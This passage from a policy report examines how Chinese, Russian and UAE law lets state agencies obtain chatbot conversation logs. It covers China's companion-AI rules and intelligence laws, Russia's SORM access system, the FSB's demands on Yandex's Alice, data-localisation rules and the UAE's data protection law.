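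Suppose the woman writes that she can't go on. The classifier flags the message, the system raises an alert, and an employee looks up her emergency contact and calls. Each step can leave an entry with a date and time. The company has good reason to keep these entries because Article 23 of the same regulation requires its safety assessment to cover how it identifies and handles such cases. Together, the entries form a searchable list of the service's most vulnerable users, with the phone number of someone close to each. In an ordinary conversation log, an officer would have to search for that information or use a model to infer it.

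When the company calls a user's emergency contact, it may reach her brother, who may be the person putting her in danger. Article 13 makes respect for privacy a general condition, but it has no exception for such a contact and doesn't specify what the company may tell him. Article 12 does not require the emergency contact to be a relative, so an adult user can lower this risk by naming a friend who already knows her secret.

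Article 22 needs a different kind of caution, because an agency that reads the assessments learns which companies hold the most revealing data. The assessments contain the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the app and how the provider deals with emergencies. They go to the Cyberspace Administration. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, points out that this regulator is formally an organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee as well as a state agency, so an outsider can't reliably tell whether a decision reflects regulation or party direction.

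### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), went further in some respects. Its Article 11 required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, called this requirement "striking and logistically complicated". They also cite Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who works on the translation project China Law Translate, who warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

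The final text no longer requires a human to take over the conversation, so employees don't have to read and answer messages live. But the provider must still take "necessary measures", and somebody has to decide whether to call the contact, so employees will presumably still read some of these conversations.

The regulator also removed a duty to report users. Article 23 of the draft required providers to restrict anyone who presented a "major safety hazard", save the records and notify the authorities. Its counterpart in the final text, Article 24, concerns hazards in the service and contains no duty to report. This is an improvement for people in distress, whom providers might have had to report to the police under the draft. Providers must still report users suspected of illegal activity, because the companion rules supplement the generative AI measures and do not remove the reporting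 duty in those measures.

Other changes increased the data that providers hold. The draft required only minors and elderly people to give an emergency contact at registration, but Article 12 of the final text has no such limit. The final text also made major financial loss a reason to call the contact. The draft barred providers from training models on a user's conversations without separate consent. Singer and Sheehan expected the regulator to soften this rule because nearly all Chinese AI companies train on such data, and the final text applies it only to sensitive personal information. Providers may therefore copy more conversations into training sets, and deleting a conversation may not remove those copies.

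### Which assistants fall outside

The companion rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. The regulation names no products. Going by its wording, a general assistant such as DeepSeek or Kimi is not covered when it answers questions and drafts documents, but it could be covered if its maker added a persistent character designed to keep the user company.

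A user who confides in an ordinary assistant every night for a year is hard to classify. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to write China's technical standards, to classify the dialogue rather than the product. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, that recognition affects its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. Under that test, a chat could become regulated halfway through. Hong made the proposal while the regulation was still a draft, and the final text doesn't adopt it.

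The companion rules probably don't cover foreign services either. Latham & Watkins note that the rules do not mention overseas providers, while the generative AI measures expressly cover them.

General assistants fall outside these rules, which has mixed consequences for privacy. Users don't have to supply an emergency contact, and companies don't have to look for signs of despair, but users also lack the specific right in Article 16 to copy and delete their chats. The Cybersecurity Law, the privacy statute and the duty to report illegal activity apply to both general assistants and companion chatbots, so the police can obtain a confession made to a work assistant as easily as one made to a virtual boyfriend.

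### Storage in China

China requires only some companies to store data in the country, although commentators often describe the requirement as universal. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law applies only to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecommunications, energy and finance networks whose failure could endanger national security. Most companion apps are unlikely to qualify. Article 40 of the Personal Information Protection Law extends the requirement to companies that handle personal information above a volume set by the Cyberspace Administration.

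Smaller companies may send data abroad, but they must use one of three procedures that Cory describes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, certification by an approved body, or a standard contract that the company files. Since 2024, some transfers covering fewer than 100,000 people have been exempt, but not if the information is sensitive. Intimate chats usually count as sensitive because the privacy statute's definition includes health, religious belief and finances. Keeping all data in China is easier for a Chinese company with Chinese users, so an assessor should assume the company does this unless the provider's documents show otherwise.

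Storing data in China also makes it harder for other governments to obtain. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to a foreign court or police force without official approval. Cory notes that the ban covers all data, however trivial, and that a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan for breaking it. If a user in Berlin has chats stored on a server in Hangzhou, a Chinese officer can therefore obtain them more easily than a German judge can. DeepSeek, whose policies a later section examines, is the best-known service affected.

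### Assistance to the police and intelligence agencies

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to provide "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. The article doesn't mention a warrant, limit the kinds of data covered, or give companies a way to object. Other statutes add more specific powers.

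- Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, the police and state security agencies may obtain data for the same two purposes after "strict" approval procedures, and the holder must cooperate.
- Under Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, state security officers may read and take documents and data with approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above.
- Under Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, in the translation used by the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, intelligence officers "may read or collect relevant files, materials or items".
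- Under Article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, internet companies must supply technical interfaces and decryption for terrorism investigations.

The first three provisions seem to describe compelled disclosure. The technical interface in the Counter-Terrorism Law is closer to direct access, though the article requires it only for preventing and investigating terrorism. Chinese law contains nothing as detailed as Russia's SORM, the system of interfaces described in the next section, but a vague duty to give "technical support" could cover a standing connection if an agency wanted one.

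The legal definition of espionage is also broader than the everyday one. NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence centre, explains that the 2023 revision extended the offence beyond state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security. This might cover a hospital employee who tells a chatbot about a disease outbreak at work. The bulletin also warns that Chinese laws may compel the Chinese employees of American companies to assist intelligence work, so an agency can approach staff at a foreign chatbot company's Shanghai office.

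Chinese law does restrict how officials handle personal information. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, agencies may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose, and Article 47 requires officials who supervise cybersecurity to keep personal information secret. An inspector who comes across the woman's chats while checking a company's servers may not sell them or pass them to her brother. Article 34 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows state bodies to process only the personal information their legal duties require. These rules give a victim grounds for complaint if an officer acts for private ends, and they may deter some of the insider abuse described in the first section.

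They offer much less protection against the agency itself. Article 32 covers cybersecurity work, not criminal investigations under Article 30. Approval comes from within the police or the security service, so no independent court decides in advance. The company must cooperate. Article 35 of the privacy statute requires state bodies to notify the people whose data they process unless notice would hinder their work, as it nearly always would in a covert investigation. Cory finds that no rule requires disclosure of state access, and that none of the major Chinese platforms operating in Southeast Asia publishes a transparency report on government demands. China fails all four tests set out earlier, although the notice requirement in Article 35 is a small qualification.

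### The dispute over Article 7

Foreign discussion of these laws usually starts with Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law. In Cory's translation, the article requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work "in accordance with law". They must also keep secret any intelligence work they learn about.

The US Department of Homeland Security has read this and related provisions as imposing an almost unlimited duty. In a 2020 advisory that Cory quotes, it concluded that Chinese companies running data centres at home or abroad may have to share data secretly with the government on request, even where that would break the law of the country where they operate. Murray Scot Tanner gave some of the reasons in a 2017 analysis for Lawfare. The law describes intelligence work so broadly that it could cover almost any political, economic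 or cultural issue. It also allows the authorities to detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but it doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failure to help.

Daum reads Article 7 more cautiously. According to Cory's summary, he considers it far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather information. The law's structure gives this reading some support. Article 7 is among the opening general provisions, where Chinese statutes often state broad civic duties, and it names no procedure, type of data or penalty. The phrase "in accordance with law" also suggests that the actual powers must come from elsewhere.

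Defenders of the broad reading can answer by pointing to Article 14, which lets intelligence agencies call on organisations and citizens for necessary support. The English versions differ on how strong this power is. In the Canadian government's translation, the agencies "request" support, whereas Cory describes an authority to insist on it. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either. The difference is probably small when the request comes from an intelligence officer, who can have someone detained for obstruction.

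Cory accepts that Daum may be right about the limits of the duty but thinks they matter little, because no independent court could hold an agency to them. Cory's argument is stronger, because a narrow legal duty protects a company only if some institution will enforce its limits. However, Cory makes it in testimony that also argues in favor of US technology firms.

For a conversation log stored in China, the dispute over Article 7 barely affects the assessment, because Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 35 of the Data Security Law would apply to the log even without Article 7. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish briefing on the intelligence law, treats it as one of several security laws that share a wide definition of national security. Article 7 matters more when a Chinese company stores its foreign users' chats abroad, for example in Singapore, because the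 Cybersecurity Law covers networks within China. The broad reading would require the parent company to fetch the data if asked, while Daum's reading might give it a legal argument for refusing. However, managers who live in Beijing would be exposed to pressure from the authorities if they made that argument.

None of this shows how often agencies ask for data. Cory concedes that the public evidence does not settle whether Chinese companies' expansion abroad serves a deliberate policy of collecting foreign data.

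### The Irish regulator's reading

The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) considered the same laws when it examined whether TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, could lawfully let staff in China view European users' data. Because the European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, EU law allows such transfers only if the company itself verifies that the data will have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

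TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law counted against it when the Irish Data Protection Commission fined it €530 million. The company had told the regulator that parts of the Chinese legal framework ruled out a finding of equivalence with EU standards. The regulator listed laws that "materially diverge" from those standards in its announcement, including laws on cybersecurity, national intelligence, counter-espionage and terrorism. TikTok maintained that those laws did not apply to data that staff only viewed remotely. The regulator found that the company had failed to adequately assess the protection under Chinese law.

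This evidence is useful because it comes from neither Washington nor a critic of the company, and because a Chinese-owned firm accepted the central legal point. It concerns what Chinese law permits, and it rests on TikTok's analysis of the statutes, not on a finding that a Chinese agency had read a European's data. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese chatbot company whose engineers can open European conversations from Beijing, even if the server is in Dublin.

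### The draft Cybercrime Law

On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a 68-article draft law that would add to these powers. Human Rights Watch's *China* opposes the bill but acknowledges that many of its provisions already exist in other laws and that some address real crimes such as fraud. Article 51 would require telecommunications, internet and banking companies to give the police technical assistance and decryption to "safeguard national security" and "investigate terrorist activities". Decryption is already compulsory in terrorism cases, so the main change would be to extend the requirement to national security in general.

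For an ordinary cloud chatbot this would make little difference, because the provider can already read the chats. It would matter for any service designed to prevent its provider from reading them. A company in China that offered such a chatbot might have to either redesign it or break the law.

Other parts of the draft would affect the earlier steps. Articles 11 to 13 restate the real-name rules, and Article 16 would require companies to verify a user's identity again when an account behaves abnormally. Articles 34 to 51 contain broad duties to monitor users and report them to the police, including for AI-generated "rumours". Article 53 would reach foreign companies that serve users in China. The draft also targets the tools for getting around the national firewall that people in China generally need to use ChatGPT. The language that the Jamestown Foundation's strongly critical *New PRC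 Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* quotes from Article 14 prohibits "illegal" production, sale, provision or use. The analysis describes the draft as a blanket ban on privacy and circumvention technology, which may be an overstatement because the word "illegal" leaves room for tools that the state approves.

The draft was not law as of 16 February 2026, when NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, last updated its entry, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The entry listed the bill as planned, with no date for a vote by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The legislature had included the project in its annual plans since 2021, but only as a backup item. Assessors should check the draft's status again before relying on it and, until it passes, treat Article 51 as a sign of what the police want.

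### Documented use of chatbot logs

Chinese law allows state agencies to obtain chatbot logs. None of the legal analyses cited above describes a case in which they did so to investigate or pressure the user. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the companies publish no figures and the intelligence law requires anyone who assists to keep it secret. Any estimate of how often this happens is therefore a guess.

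A Shanghai prosecution shows that intimate chats can end up in a criminal case. In September 2025 a district court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. The material consisted of sexual conversations between the app's characters and its users, so the case depended on what users had written and received in private. The case is not evidence that the police identified or threatened any users, but it gives them a reason for concern unrelated to espionage or dissent, because an investigation of the provider can expose their conversations.

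## Checking the law in Russia

Chinese law requires companies to help the police but is vague about how. Russian law is more specific and requires certain online services to store their users' messages in Russia and install equipment that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, search those messages. This standing connection is the direct access described in the first section. The rules were written for phone companies and messengers, so the main uncertainty is how far they apply to chatbots.

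### How the connection works

The equipment is part of a system called SORM, from the Russian for "system for operative investigative activities". Meduza's *Russia’s surveillance expansion isn’t really about telecoms anymore* describes it as a server with a dedicated line to FSB equipment, which gives the agency phone calls, text messages, internet traffic and other data. A connection to a chatbot, if it followed the same design, would work roughly like this:

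1. The user's message reaches the provider's server, which decrypts it.
2. The provider stores the message, with the account, time and network address, where the SORM server can reach it.
3. An FSB officer enters a search at the agency's end, perhaps a phone number or a name.
4. The results come back over the dedicated line, and nobody at the provider has to read or approve anything.

Under compelled disclosure, the third step would be a letter to the provider, whose lawyer could check who signed it, ask for it to cover a shorter period or refuse. With SORM, the company's last chance to object comes when it installs the equipment.

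Telecom operators are no longer the only companies that must connect. Meduza also lists hosting providers, freight forwarders (under a draft order), organizers of information dissemination, and any organisation that runs its own network and has its own block of internet addresses. The last group may include large IT companies, banks and universities. These owners must keep records for three years of everything users do in their systems and pass them to the FSB. According to Meduza, the recorded actions include registrations, orders and "requests for reference information".

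A question to a chatbot could plausibly count as a request for reference information, although no known ruling confirms this. If it does, the FSB has a way to reach chatbots run by large companies without relying on the better-known register of organizers. The technical obstacles are also shrinking. An order that the Digital Development Ministry published in spring 2026 specifies the software these network owners must use. Anton Nesterov, who researches censorship and surveillance, told Meduza that a company in several categories could probably meet the requirements for all of them by adding a software module, without installing a separate device for each.

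The FSB can easily find out who wrote a message in such a system, because telecom operators already send it their subscribers' passport details, addresses, taxpayer numbers, bank account details and locations. If the woman from the earlier sections lives in Yekaterinburg and signs in with her phone number, an officer needs only that number to find her.

### Which services are on the register

Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, keeps the register of organizers of information dissemination. According to РИА Новости's *Apple и Microsoft внесли в реестр организаторов распространения информации* (2026), the legal definition of an organizer covers anyone who runs systems or programs intended to receive, transmit, deliver or process internet users' electronic messages.

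The definition doesn't require a human recipient, so it could cover chatbots, which receive and process messages, as well as the messengers and social networks most people would think of. Practising lawyers already read it broadly. BGP Litigation's *Intellectual Property and Technology* warns that a website may qualify merely because visitors can write to its support staff, and lists banks, airlines, clinics and online shops among the companies at risk. If a support chat is enough for a site to qualify, it is hard to see why a chatbot site wouldn't.

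Companies can register themselves. According to Говорит Москва's *РКН включил Apple Inc. и Microsoft в реестр организаторов распространения информации*, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, may also add a company to the register if it has twice refused to register, and the company then risks a fine and the blocking of its service. IAPP's *Why Russia blocked four messengers*, an older account from a privacy professionals' association, reports that services that ignored the regulator's requests for information had five business days to reply and then 15 calendar days to correct the violation before the blocking procedure began.

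Roskomnadzor added Apple and Microsoft to its register of organisers of information dissemination on 2 October 2026. *Microsoft и Apple включены в реестр организаторов распространения информации* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, also names Google. Registration gives a foreign company duties under Russian law, but it doesn't put a SORM server in the company's data centres outside Russia. If the company refuses to comply, Russia can fine it or block its service, and a blocked service at least collects no new Russian conversations.

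It is unconfirmed whether the register lists Alice, the assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, or GigaChat, made by the state-owned Sberbank. An assessor should search the register for the company, the product and the web address, since one company can run several services. Finding no entry would be only mildly reassuring, because the FSB has already demanded data from Alice and both companies are probably large enough to fall under the separate rules for network owners.

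### What a registered service must keep

Since 1 January 2026, organizers have had to keep records about messages and users for three years. This period does not apply to the messages themselves. *TMT Legal Digest*, a review of 2025 by the Russian law firm ALRUD, confirms the date and the period. The table combines РИА Новости's summary of the rules for organizers with Meduza's summary of the rules for network owners.

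| What the company stores in Russia | Who must store it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The messages themselves: text, voice, images, video | Organizers of information dissemination | Up to six months |
| Records that a message was sent, received or processed, and information about the user | Organizers of information dissemination | Three years |
| Users' actions, payments, personal details and location, and whatever their devices transmit automatically | Owners of networks with their own address block | Three years |

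Suppose the woman's chatbot is on the register. She writes about her partner on 1 February 2026 and deletes the message that evening. The company may have to keep the text until 1 August 2026, and must keep the record that she wrote something until 1 February 2029. Deleting the message therefore gives her little protection from the FSB during those six months. However, another Meduza article on the same legislation gives three months for written correspondence and six for voice recordings, so it is safer to assume six for both.

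The duty to store contents comes from the Yarovaya law, a package of anti-terrorism amendments that the president signed in July 2016. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, notes that the same law gives the security services remote access to the stored data and requires internet services to help them decipher encoded messages. In practice this means handing over encryption keys. Like the decryption duty in China's draft Cybercrime Law, this requirement matters mainly for services designed so that the provider can't read the conversations.

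### What a request count leaves out

A transparency report counts the demands a company receives. Suppose the police send a Russian provider 1,000 written requests in a year while FSB officers run 50,000 searches over the dedicated line. The provider would truthfully report 1,000 because it never saw the searches. If the FSB then moved more of its work to the line, the published figure would fall and the service would look safer.

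Russian rules also restrict what companies may publish. The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders Messaging Apps to Hide Cooperation With Law Enforcement* reports a decree that gives messengers three months from an FSB request to provide remote access and requires them to ensure "the non-disclosure of any information regarding specific facts and contents" of their cooperation. Yandex nevertheless publishes some request figures, which are discussed in a later section.

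Accounts differ on whether the FSB needs a court order to obtain communications from companies. The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* says companies must hand them over when shown a court order. The Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state* says they must do so on request, even without one. The Zakharov judgment, cited in the first section, helps explain how both accounts could arise. Russian law required officers to get a judge's authorisation before intercepting communications, but not to show it to the phone company, which could not know whether it existed. The European Court of Human Rights regarded that arrangement as particularly open to abuse.

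On the four tests, Russian law requires officers to go to court, but there is no reliable way to make them do so. Once the equipment is running, the provider can't refuse an individual search and isn't allowed to disclose its cooperation. Users can't count on being told about a search, because the provider doesn't know when one happens. A provider can still refuse to install the equipment, as Yandex has done.

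### The FSB's demand for Alice's data

Yandex released Alice in 2017 as a voice assistant for things like weather forecasts and web searches, and reported more than 64 million users by October 2024. It runs on phones and on smart speakers, which also control lights and appliances. English-language reports often call it Alisa.

The FSB wanted round-the-clock remote access to information from Yandex's smart-home system. Yandex didn't provide it, and the agency drew up a report of non-compliance on 28 May 2025. On 10 June, a Moscow judge fined the company 10,000 rubles (about $124) for failing to obey an order to correct the violation, according to Meduza's *Always listening* (2025). The Moscow Times adds that Yandex sent nobody to the hearing. The case stayed out of the news until late August, when a Telegram channel about the digital-signature industry noticed it.

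The FSB's exact request is not public. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human rights group First Department, suggested that the agency might use all of the system's capabilities, including listening to users' interactions with it and reaching other devices in the home, but he was speculating about what access would allow. Yandex's developers maintain that the speaker sends only speech addressed to it, and 2019 tests by Roskomsvoboda, a Russian internet-freedom project, supported them. If that still holds, a search of the stored data would not reveal other conversations in the home, but it would still expose what people had confided to Alice.

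This was the first known demand of its kind to involve the smart-home system, but Yandex had received earlier ones for other services. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* reports that the same judge had already fined the company, 10,000 rubles each time, for refusing the FSB access to information on those services. They included its geolocation service and private chats, according to The Moscow Times.

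Industry sources explained these refusals to the business newspaper Vedomosti by saying that connecting a service to the FSB is expensive and technically complex, while the fines are small. One called the stand-off "an old story". The explanation is believable, since even a fine every month would cost Yandex only 120,000 rubles a year, or about $1,500. It also means that users can't count on the refusal to last, because a company that resists because compliance is expensive will probably comply when the equipment gets cheaper or the fines get bigger.

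Larger fines would be easy to introduce. In 2025 the lower house of parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would fine companies 500,000 to 700,000 rubles for breaking the rules on how Russian websites verify their users. These fines would be at least fifty times what Yandex paid. ALRUD also notes that since January 2026 hosting providers have faced new penalties if they fail to cooperate with the security services over the equipment.

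The case matters for other chatbots because of how the FSB read the law. According to Vedomosti's sources, cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe, the rules had seemed to apply mainly to messengers, but the agency could now in effect demand data from almost any IT service. Maksim Ali, a lawyer who follows the industry, took a similar view. A speaker that answers questions is much more like a chatbot than a messenger, so it would be hard to argue that the FSB's reading excludes Alice's chat window.

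Yandex had not commented publicly when the case came to light, and it is unknown whether the company has since complied. The fine shows that the FSB still lacked the access it wanted to this system in June 2025, but the agency may since have obtained the data in another way.

### Copies of whole databases

Since 1 April 2026 the FSB has had the right to demand free copies of all or part of an organisation's databases. Meduza quotes the amended law on the FSB, which limits this right to databases "containing information necessary to fulfill the obligations assigned" to the agency. Those obligations include counter-intelligence and fighting terrorism, so the limit excludes very little.

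The only exception to this right is for databases that the security services already reach through their own technical equipment, meaning SORM. The FSB can therefore search a connected service through SORM and demand a copy of the database from an unconnected one. A small companion app whose operator has never heard of the register could receive such a demand, and so could Yandex for any system it has declined to connect.

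Unlike a search, a copy leaves the FSB with data that the provider no longer controls and that a user can't erase by deleting her account. Officers could combine it with population records or another company's data, or load it into a system like PAUK, the planned FSB chatbot described earlier. No source reports that the agency has obtained conversation logs through such a copy. Meduza's account doesn't mention a penalty for refusing, so the power may for now be weaker than it sounds.

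Under a separate rule, the Digital Development Ministry, a civilian body, has been able since 1 September 2025 to require organisations to strip personal data of identifying details and submit them to a state data platform. ALRUD's description of the rule doesn't single out chat logs. If the ministry did ask for them, removing names would protect people less than it does in a table of ages and postcodes, as the section on re-identification explains.

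### Where personal data must be stored

Article 18(5) of Russia's Personal Data Act has long required companies to keep citizens' personal data on servers in the country. Since 1 July 2025, it has prohibited companies collecting Russian citizens' data from using databases outside Russia to record, store, update or extract them.

ALRUD interprets this to mean that the first database must be in Russia, but that the company may send a copy abroad under the rules on cross-border transfers once collection is complete. It is hard to say when a chatbot has finished collecting data. Collection through a form presumably ends when the user presses "submit", but a conversation has no such moment, because every message may contain new personal data and the model has to process each one immediately to reply. To comply, a foreign chatbot company would have to write every message to a Russian database before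 its servers abroad could process it.

Users would be safer if a company ignored the rule than if it complied, unless the authorities blocked the service. Complying puts a copy of their conversations within reach of Russian agencies, even if the company keeps another in its home country. Ignoring the rule breaks Russian law but leaves the only copy abroad.

ALRUD notes that the rule doesn't affect data a company receives from someone other than the person concerned. The rule therefore covers what the woman writes about herself, but arguably not what she writes about her partner. This gap is unlikely to help the partner, because the same message contains information about both of them.

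### The AI law of July 2026

Russia's first law on AI, Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, does not ban foreign chatbots. An earlier draft would have banned cross-border AI services, but the drafters removed that provision after the presidential council on civil legislation criticised the bill, mainly over copyright and conflicts with the Civil Code. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the resulting law as mainly an incentive for Russian developers.

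It applies to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Any well-known chatbot exceeds that. Russian developers may apply for one of two special statuses, which bring state support and access to government work.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | A company under Russian control |
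| Components | The Russian developer must carry out the whole development itself and be able to reproduce it | May include foreign components under an open-source licence, such as the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek |
| Users' requests and data | In data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies | The same |
| Official check | Compliance with Russian law and "traditional" moral values | The same |

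A national model built on DeepSeek does not send conversations to China, because the developer downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. Where the conversations go depends on who runs the model, and both statuses require it to be run in Russia.

The AI law's local processing rule also covers more people than the personal data rule, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. The Personal Data Act requires Russian citizens' personal data to be kept in a database in Russia, but anyone can own the building. The AI law covers all data from any user and requires the building to belong to a Russian company. A Kazakh student who confides in a national model would therefore have her chats stored in Russia too.

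None of the three law firms that summarise the law describes a new power for the FSB. The law affects surveillance indirectly, by encouraging people to use services that existing powers cover. The government may also decide that only sovereign or national models are allowed in certain cases. The drafters mainly had state information systems in mind, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list of cases could grow. If it came to include hospitals or schools, a patient or pupil might have no alternative to using such a model.

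These provisions are not yet fully in force. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the general rules took effect on 1 September 2026 and the developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027. Models already used in a restricted sector on that date may stay in use until 1 September 2032, provided they process and store data in Russia. The authorities haven't yet set any penalties.

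Foreign chatbots thus remain legal, but using one to process personal data may count as a cross-border transfer that must be reported to Roskomnadzor. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise companies against entering personal data into AI systems at all. Officials also discourage the use of foreign services. In November 2026 the Interior Ministry warned that ChatGPT secretly stores personal information and builds a "digital dossier" on its users (РАПСИ, *ChatGPT тайно собирает цифровое досье на пользователей*, 2026). OpenAI does store conversations and memories, but it documents this openly. The warning would apply equally to any Russian assistant that remembers its users, and the Interior Ministry can get a dossier from a Russian assistant more easily.

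### Chatbots inside Max

Max is Russia's state-backed messenger, and since 1 September 2025 sellers have had to preinstall it on phones and tablets. Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025) describes the chatbot GigaChat as built into the app, and another chatbot, Alice, has since appeared there.

Most of the uncertainty about the register disappears when a chatbot runs inside a messenger. Max carries users' messages, so it fits the definition of an organizer, whatever the status of Alice or GigaChat alone. A question typed to GigaChat in Max passes through the messenger's servers before it reaches the model, so two companies may hold it, each with its own retention rules and duties to the FSB. Someone who wants to use GigaChat would do better to open it outside Max.

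Alice itself has advised people against using Max. Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia’s state-backed Max messenger* reports that Alice, asked about the messenger's security, replied that it lacks end-to-end encryption, sends data to servers belonging to the internet company VK, and may give metadata to government agencies on a lawful request. Alice also suggested keeping Max on a separate phone. Meduza credits the discovery to the Russian outlet Verstka. These answers are poor evidence, because a language model produces them from text it was trained on or found, and Alice has no special information about Max's servers. An assessor can better check the claims against Max's privacy policy or a technical analysis.

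### Alice's permissions on phones

In early August 2026 the Digital Development Ministry published new draft rules for preinstalled software. The draft described an assistant that could use a phone's system functions and hardware, open other apps, read notifications and handle logins. This appears to be Alice AI, which is already on the list of apps that sellers must preinstall from 2027. Meduza's *Yandex’s AI assistant could gain expanded permissions on mobile devices* reports that a source told the newspaper Kommersant the assistant could gain access to banking apps and have far greater rights to user data than any other app on the list.

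The ministry then withdrew the draft for revision and said it was still discussing the changes with the industry. Vedomosti's *В «Яндексе» опровергли наличие у «Алисы» полного доступа к данным пользователей* (2026) reports that on 2 September Boris Ryutin, who leads the security group for Alice AI at Yandex, denied that the assistant gets unlimited access to user data, including banking apps. Very few apps have unlimited access to anything, so his denial does not rule out extensive access.

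Notifications matter most for private life. A phone decrypts incoming messages before displaying them, even those from apps with end-to-end encryption, so an assistant that can read notifications could read what the woman's partner writes to her on Signal. If it also sent that text to Yandex's servers for processing, a conversation the two women had taken care to keep private would end up on a server in Russia. The draft as published did not go that far, and it may never become law. Until the ministry publishes a new version, the sensible precaution is to check which permissions the assistant has on a phone and switch off those it doesn't need.

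### Fines for searching, and questions to a chatbot

Since 1 September 2025, Russia has fined people for looking for extremist material as well as for spreading it. Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offences sets a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for intentionally searching for or accessing such material. The article covers material on the Justice Ministry's official list and also "other extremist materials", which people can't look up in advance. *Russia*, a 2026 briefing on internet censorship carried by the refugee-information database ecoi.net, notes that the offence includes searches made through a VPN.

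The article doesn't mention chatbots, and no court is known to have applied it to one. The easiest case for a prosecutor would be an assistant that searches the web, because it searches on the user's behalf when asked to find a banned book. If the model reproduces a passage from memory, the prosecutor could argue that the user accessed the material without searching for it. A general question about why the book is banned should fall outside the article, at least on its wording.

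Much depends on intention, and a chat log can reveal more about it than a search history because users often explain to a chatbot why they want to know something. The explanation can help the defence, for example if a student wrote that she was preparing a seminar, or the prosecution, if a user wrote that he agreed with the banned group. The chatbot's answers are weaker proof of what the user was looking for, because they can include unwelcome sources that nobody asked for. In August 2025, GigaChat was recommending Meduza and other outlets that Russia labels "foreign agents" or "undesirable", although those labels are legally separate from extremism.

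The woman has more reason to worry than the size of the fine suggests. A same-sex relationship is not in itself a crime in Russia, but in November 2023 the Supreme Court banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist. Nobody outside the security services can say with confidence which texts about her own life an officer might now call extremist. If she asks a chatbot to find a support group, an officer could try to treat the question as a search for extremist material. There is no reported case of this, and the argument might fail, but she would have to defend herself in public, and her brother could attend.

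### What is known about prosecutions

The first reported case under the new provision began with web browsing. According to ALRUD, the man said he had come across the articles by accident. His telecom operator denied giving the FSB any data about his requests. In court, an FSB official refused to explain how the agency had intercepted the traffic, citing state secrecy. The court sent the papers back, then accepted a revised version and fined him 3,000 rubles.

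With SORM, one would expect the FSB to have the data even when the operator hands over nothing. The case doesn't prove that the FSB used SORM, since the operator may have been wrong or the agency may have had another source. But it does document the FSB using intercepted private browsing to punish someone for what he read, which is closer to this report's concern than any of the Chinese evidence.

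There appear to be no reports of a Russian prosecution that relied on a chatbot log. This is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be in a country where prosecutors must disclose where their evidence came from. The man in this case never learned how the FSB knew what he had read, and a defendant exposed by his chatbot logs might not learn how he was caught either.

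## Checking the law in the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have modern data protection laws that give people the right to see and erase their personal data and set penalties for companies that misuse it. Both laws make wide exceptions for security, and the two countries' published rules contain less detail than Russia's on how officials obtain the data. ChatGPT and other foreign chatbots are legal and openly available in both countries, so a user's conversation log may well be on a server abroad.

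The largest difference from China and Russia is that, in much of the Gulf, an intimate disclosure in a chatbot log may itself be evidence of a crime.

### The data protection laws

Suppose the woman from the earlier sections lives in Dubai. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) classifies any data that reveal a person's family, religious beliefs or sexual condition as sensitive, so her message about her partner qualifies. The company that runs the chatbot must secure the message, and if the company processes a large volume of sensitive data, it must assess the risks in advance.

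These duties do little to keep the message from the state. Article 4 lets a company process data without consent when the processing is necessary for the public interest, relates to "judicial or security procedures" or fulfils a duty under another law. Article 2 exempts government bodies, and all personal data held by security and judicial authorities, from the law, so the police have no duties under it when they handle their copy of the message. If the woman asks the company who has seen her data, Article 13 lets it refuse when an answer would conflict with an investigation.

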